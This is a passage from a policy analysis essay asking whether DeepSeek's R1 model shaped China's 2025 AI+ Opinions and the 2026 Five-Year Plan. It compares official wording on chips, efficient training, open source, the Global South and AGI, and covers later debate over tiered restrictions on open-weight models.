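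The economic trouble was severe, with property investment down 10% and many local governments unable to pay salaries. The NDRC was still dealing with weak demand when it held a press conference on the AI+ Opinions on 29 August 2025. SESEC's summary lists low household spending and confidence, fiercer competition between companies and falling returns on investment. The NDRC expected the initiative to raise demand, speed up the shift to new sources of growth and attract foreign investment, according to 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site. Weak demand, rather than DeepSeek, explains why consumption is one of the six fields in the AI+ Opinions, which encourage smart appliances and AI companions.

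Officials usually make the economic case with the phrase "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth driven by new technology rather than by more labour and capital. China Electronics News used the phrase to explain the AI+ initiative in March 2024, Beijing and Henan used it in their plans that year, and the State Council used it in the AI+ Opinions. The initiative's stated purpose was therefore much the same before and after R1.

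American chip controls best explain the emphasis on self-reliance. They did less damage at first than people in China had feared, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. But nobody knew this in late 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment paper says the controls looked like a possibly existential threat to Chinese AI. The US tightened them again in 2025 by restricting the H20, one of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market.

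The controls also make it harder to credit DeepSeek with the call for more efficient training, since DeepSeek's method and the government's interest in efficiency could both be responses to the same chip shortage. R1 did make the call more credible by showing that efficient training could produce a model near the frontier.

### The gap between the slogan and the plan

The continuity view explains the timing least well. The NDRC and ten other ministries began drafting the Internet+ opinions in March 2015, according to USITO's *NDRC and MIIT Provide Detail for 'Internet Plus' Action Plan*, and the State Council issued them that July. For AI+, almost 17 months passed between the announcement of the initiative and the approval of a plan. As late as July 2025, Singer and Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment paper described it as a "policy meme", a rallying cry without a plan of action or a division of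 tasks among ministries.

They were writing within weeks of the approval, so a detailed text probably existed by then. Even the published version, which names the NDRC as coordinator, gives no other ministry a specific job. Liaoning, a province in the industrial north-east, had already responded to the slogan with a plan to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

Even so, an old slogan cannot explain why the State Council turned it into a national plan in the summer of 2025 rather than a year earlier. ChatGPT, the first chip controls and the weak economy were all already present in 2024. The most obvious new development in Chinese AI between those two summers was R1 and the rush of local adoption that followed it.

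The trade war with the United States and new chip restrictions may also have influenced the plans. The trade war had worsened the economic outlook, and the restrictions made self-reliance more pressing. The political calendar may have affected the timing. The Party was due to adopt its Recommendations for the new Five-Year Plan in October, and the AI+ Opinions set goals for 2030, the plan's last year. Officials who wanted AI+ secure in that plan had good reason to finish the Opinions by the summer, whether or not DeepSeek had succeeded.

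## What the wording of the documents shows

If DeepSeek shaped a clause's content, the clause should be new since 2024 and fit the company's example better than it fits the chip shortage or older policy. It would probably also last into the Five-Year Plan. The table follows five subjects from the AI+ Opinions, which the State Council issued in August 2025, through the CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) to the final Outline of March 2026. The Outline's English wording comes from *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform.

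| Subject | AI+ Opinions | Recommendations | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Several technical paths, more efficient training and inference | Breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology | Efficient training and inference again, plus a list of promising techniques |
| Chips | Innovation in AI chips and the software that supports them | "Unconventional measures" for integrated circuits | High-performance AI chips, a "controllable" hardware and software ecosystem |
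| Computing clusters | Breakthroughs in very large clusters | A national computing network | Feasibility studies for very large clusters |
| Open source | A full measure on communities, incentives and university credit | Nothing | Two sentences |
| Global South | Open technology, help in building AI capabilities | General support, with no mention of AI | Help in building AI capabilities, a new international AI organisation |

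### Efficient training and the demand for chips

Measure 7 of the AI+ Opinions is the passage most likely to reflect DeepSeek's influence. It calls for new model architectures and for research on "more efficient model training and inference methods" (inference means running a trained model). DeepSeek was famous for this kind of work. The 2024 Government Work Report gave the AI+ initiative a single clause and had nothing so specific. The Outline repeats the request almost word for word.

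But the chip shortage could explain the request just as well. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China attributes the Outline's emphasis on efficiency to American export controls. Most of what she describes concerns hardware. The government wants to pool computing power nationally, send work to underused data centres, stop local officials from building unneeded ones, and move companies and agencies onto public clouds. A state-backed think tank puts China's rate of cloud use at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States, because state firms and agencies have tended to install their own machines. All these small installations draw on the same limited supply of AI chips.

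R1 probably made that problem worse, since it gave hospitals and county governments a reason to run models on their own premises. If so, the Outline's support for public clouds is partly a reaction against how people used DeepSeek.

In measure 7 the State Council also supports "multi-path" exploration, meaning that researchers should pursue several technical approaches at once. In the *China Bulletin* (2026), staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, describe a similar range of approaches in the Outline and interpret it as a hedge against the chip controls. The techniques the Outline singles out include models that handle images and sound as well as text, AI agents, and AI in robots. The staff match these to recent work by Alibaba, the start-up Manus and China's robot makers. They do not list DeepSeek, and a government convinced that DeepSeek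 had found the right approach would have had less reason to hedge.

Measure 9 is even harder to attribute to DeepSeek. In it, the State Council asked for breakthroughs in AI chips and in very large computing clusters. The popular lesson of R1 was that clever engineering could make up for missing hardware, and if the State Council had believed this, it could have asked for less hardware. Liang Wenfeng does not seem to believe it either. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that he told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, and that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

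The planners did become more cautious about the clusters, which by March 2026 needed feasibility studies first. Schaefer's account of wasted data centres seems to explain this better than the idea that the government had learned from DeepSeek to manage with less. The caution did not extend to chips, since the same Outline calls for high-performance AI chips.

### University credit for open-source work

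The case for DeepSeek's influence should be strongest on open source, since ChinaTalk calls the State Council's support for it the lesson of the "DeepSeek moment". In measure 11, the State Council calls for livelier developer communities, shared models, tools and datasets, and Chinese projects with international influence. Little of this was new in principle, given the 2017 AI plan and Beijing's 2024 request for open foundation models. Sheehan thinks the supporting measures largely rehash existing policy. He singles out measure 11's idea of university credit for open-source contributions as "pretty novel", though "quite marginal".

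The State Council encourages, but does not require, universities to count students' open-source contributions towards course credit and to recognise those of teaching staff as achievements. A student could, for instance, get credit for fixing a widely used AI tool. The State Council does not say how to judge the contributions.

Sheehan judges the idea to be new, but the case for linking it to DeepSeek is weaker. R1 brought China a great deal of prestige, and officials may have wanted more young people to work in the same way. But DeepSeek is a private laboratory that publishes finished models, and credit for coursework would do little to produce another such laboratory. It would do more to increase activity in open-source communities, which the NDRC, the planning agency behind the Opinions, complained was too low in August 2025. Sheehan also lists the credit among the low-cost steps open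 to a government that cannot afford the usual subsidies. DeepSeek's fame may have helped get the idea accepted, but inactive open-source communities and a shortage of money are enough to explain it.

The Outline, published seven months after the AI+ Opinions, does not repeat the idea of giving credit for open-source work. Its section on how universities and other employers should assess researchers gives weight to new technologies and products but leaves out open source, and its chapters on AI do not mention the credit either. Universities can still act on the AI+ Opinions.

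The rest of measure 11 was shortened to two sentences. One, at the end of a section on the digital economy, commits the government to strengthening the open-source ecosystem. The other, in a box about global cooperation, commits it to speeding up open-source communities worldwide. The USCC staff trace this support to the 2017 plan and the previous Five-Year Plan as well as to the AI+ Opinions. The shortening makes it hard to argue that open source had become central to the country's strategy. But it doesn't prove that the government had lost interest, because a five-year plan has less room for detail than a document devoted to AI.

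### Open technology for the Global South

The State Council also promised to push for "open-source and accessible" AI technology and to help countries of the Global South build their own capabilities. China had made much the same promises in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, fifteen months before DeepSeek released R1.

China had more to offer than before. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. DeepSeek contributed to this, but Alibaba's Qwen has the most derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with more than 100,000. Singapore's national AI programme also chose Qwen for a recent model.

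The offer has political uses that do not depend on any one company. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. The Outline proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed up as founding members in July 2026. The pledge therefore lasted better than almost anything else in the AI+ Opinions, but it is also one of the clearest examples of a policy that predates R1.

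### What the Party left out of the Recommendations

The Recommendations do not mention open source in either the official English version or the Chinese text. The nearest phrase is a call for "an open and globally competitive innovation ecosystem", which concerns research in general. The document also contains nothing about large language models.

AI appears by name eight times in the Chinese text, mostly in a single item on digital development. The CPC Central Committee wants the AI+ initiative to advance "across the board" and China to "gain the edge in AI industrial application". It asks for a more efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data, which is a broader aim than more efficient training. A whole part of the document covers self-reliance in science and technology, where the Committee promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in six fields. The list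 of fields starts with integrated circuits and does not include AI.

The timing gave DeepSeek a very good chance to influence this text. *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee* (Xi, 2025) gives the dates. The Committee asked for opinions on 22 January 2025, two days after R1 came out. The drafting group, which Xi led, first met on 11 February, when DeepSeek was widely in the news. It sent out a draft for comment on 4 August, four days after a State Council meeting approved the AI+ Opinions. Premier Li Qiang chaired that meeting and was also a deputy head of the drafting group. At least some of the drafters must have known about both DeepSeek and measure 11, but they still left out open source.

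The Recommendations give general guidance and leave the detail to the Outline, which partly explains what they omit, but they do mention brain-computer interfaces, the digital currency and the upgrading of rural toilets. Xi did not mention AI when he explained the draft to the plenum. He asked officials to "refrain from rushing headlong into new initiatives", a more cautious message than the excitement of that spring.

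Yin Hejun, the science minister, presented the AI passages to the press on 24 October. He listed large models among China's achievements and promised new model algorithms, high-performance chips and AI as a "global public good". The account of his remarks in People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *"15th Five-Year Plan" Recommendations Clarify Priorities for the Information and Communications Industry* (2025) mentions neither DeepSeek nor open source.

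AI is nevertheless much more prominent in the 2026 Outline than in the 2021 one (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和 2035 年远景目标纲要*). The part of the 2021 Outline on digital development had four chapters, on the digital economy, society, government and "ecosystem", and none had AI or computing power in its title. The corresponding part of the 2026 Outline opens with a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data.

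### Fifty-two mentions of AI

Writing in the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new Outline, against six in its predecessor. In the five years between the two, ChatGPT appeared, the United States cut off China's supply of advanced chips, and the Chinese property market collapsed. Any of these could have produced many of the extra mentions.

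Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute emphasizes the first two. He points out that the previous plan came before both the main chip controls and the boom in generative AI. He finds that the new plan focuses more on security, and that chips are now part of an effort to control every layer of the technology, from processors to software and data. Another word count supports this reading. The USCC staff found that "reform and opening up", the slogan of China's market reforms since 1978, fell from seven mentions to one, which they connect with the focus on self-reliance.

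Neither of the two DigiChina forum contributors who discuss DeepSeek treats it as a cause of the plan. Charles Sun of Yale describes R1's permissive licence as a commercial bet that "happens to serve state goals". He argues that when computing power is scarce, a company can sensibly give its model away and compete on efficiency. He describes influence as running mostly from the government to companies, through incentives such as a proposed 20% advantage for domestic products in public procurement.

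Chen (2026) calls the Outline's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin. This doesn't contradict Chorzempa, who compares the Outline with the plan before it, while Chen compares it with the success of Chinese companies, which had made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models by March 2026. But a subdued tone doesn't fit well with the theory that R1 gave the leadership new confidence, or with the impression of Meicen Sun, the researcher who noticed that Chinese policymakers no longer talked about catching up. The leadership may have become confident about Chinese models while remaining worried about chips and jobs. The Outline's wording would fit that explanation, but it would also fit ordinary bureaucratic caution.

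### Artificial general intelligence

DeepSeek's goal differs greatly from the government's, so the plans' wording can help show whether the company influenced them. Liang has said publicly that he wants to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), which American definitions usually describe as AI with human-like abilities. If officials had adopted DeepSeek's view of what AI is for, the plans should feature AGI prominently.

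Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not appear in the AI+ Opinions or the Recommendations. In the Outline, part of one sentence may refer to it, about "exploring pathways towards general AI". Triolo takes this to mean AGI. Johanna Costigan, a writer who also contributed to the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a humanlike mind. She notes that the 2026 Government Work Report does not mention the subject, and concludes that Beijing regards it as worth researching over several years but not urgent. In a box about brain science, the Outline sets a more ambitious goal of building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", an approach that owes little to DeepSeek's language models.

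Julian Gewirtz, another analyst of China, has raised the possibility that the talk of applications in public documents is a smokescreen for work on AGI. Sheehan accepts that nobody can rule this out, and that a secret programme might be receiving considerable resources. But he expects the AI+ initiative to be the Party's largest effort in the coming years to mobilise money, chips, talent and officials' energy. These are all scarce, so if the leadership cared most about AGI, a smokescreen on this scale would divert a lot of resources from its main goal.

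Sheehan's reply is persuasive about the main direction of policy, but it cannot rule out a smaller programme alongside the public one. DeepSeek might have inspired such a programme without leaving any trace in the documents, though that would not be influence on these two plans.

### Second thoughts about open models

The strongest official praise for open models came in March 2026. That month's Government Work Report, as Chorzempa quotes it, said Chinese models had "spearheaded the development of the global open-source AI ecosystem", and the government promised to support open-source communities. A year earlier, the premier had promised only to apply large models widely. The 2026 wording is better evidence for ChinaTalk's view than anything in the Five-Year Plan, because officials were now treating openness as a national success. By then, though, DeepSeek shared that success with Alibaba,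 Moonshot and others.

R1 had helped persuade some of those companies to release their models openly. Cheung and Wang report that Li Zixuan, a product director at the AI company Zhipu, said its main model was closed in 2024, but R1 changed its leaders' minds. They saw that a company could become famous by giving its model away and still earn money from related services. ByteDance, however, kept its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3 Max, one of its strongest. Chorzempa observes that nothing in the Outline would stop a company from keeping its models closed.

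Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting the most advanced models. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

Legal scholars had been working on rules that would vary with a model's power. At a discussion convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels:

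| Type of technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers register it with regulators and may release it |
| Strategic and at the frontier | Security assessment and export controls |
| Core to national security | No open release in principle, or only within strict limits |

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a ban on publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of an unofficial model law on AI, also favours tiered rules. He published an article on the law of open-source models in 2024, so scholars had begun to consider how to govern open models before R1 existed.

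The reasons for keeping models open remain strong. Cheung and Wang point out that a ministry, bank or army unit with its own copy of a model can run it offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. Chinese chip makers can also adapt their products to models whose weights are public. These security and self-reliance arguments would hold for any good Chinese model.

In August 2026 Cheung and Wang found that the tiered rules had not reached legislation. Moonshot had published the full weights of its powerful Kimi K3 model on 27 July, almost three weeks after the report of the ministry's talks. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that such releases changed little for China's security, partly because the United States already had better models and was the only rival able to run the Chinese ones on a threatening scale. That argument will weaken if Chinese models catch up with American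 ones.
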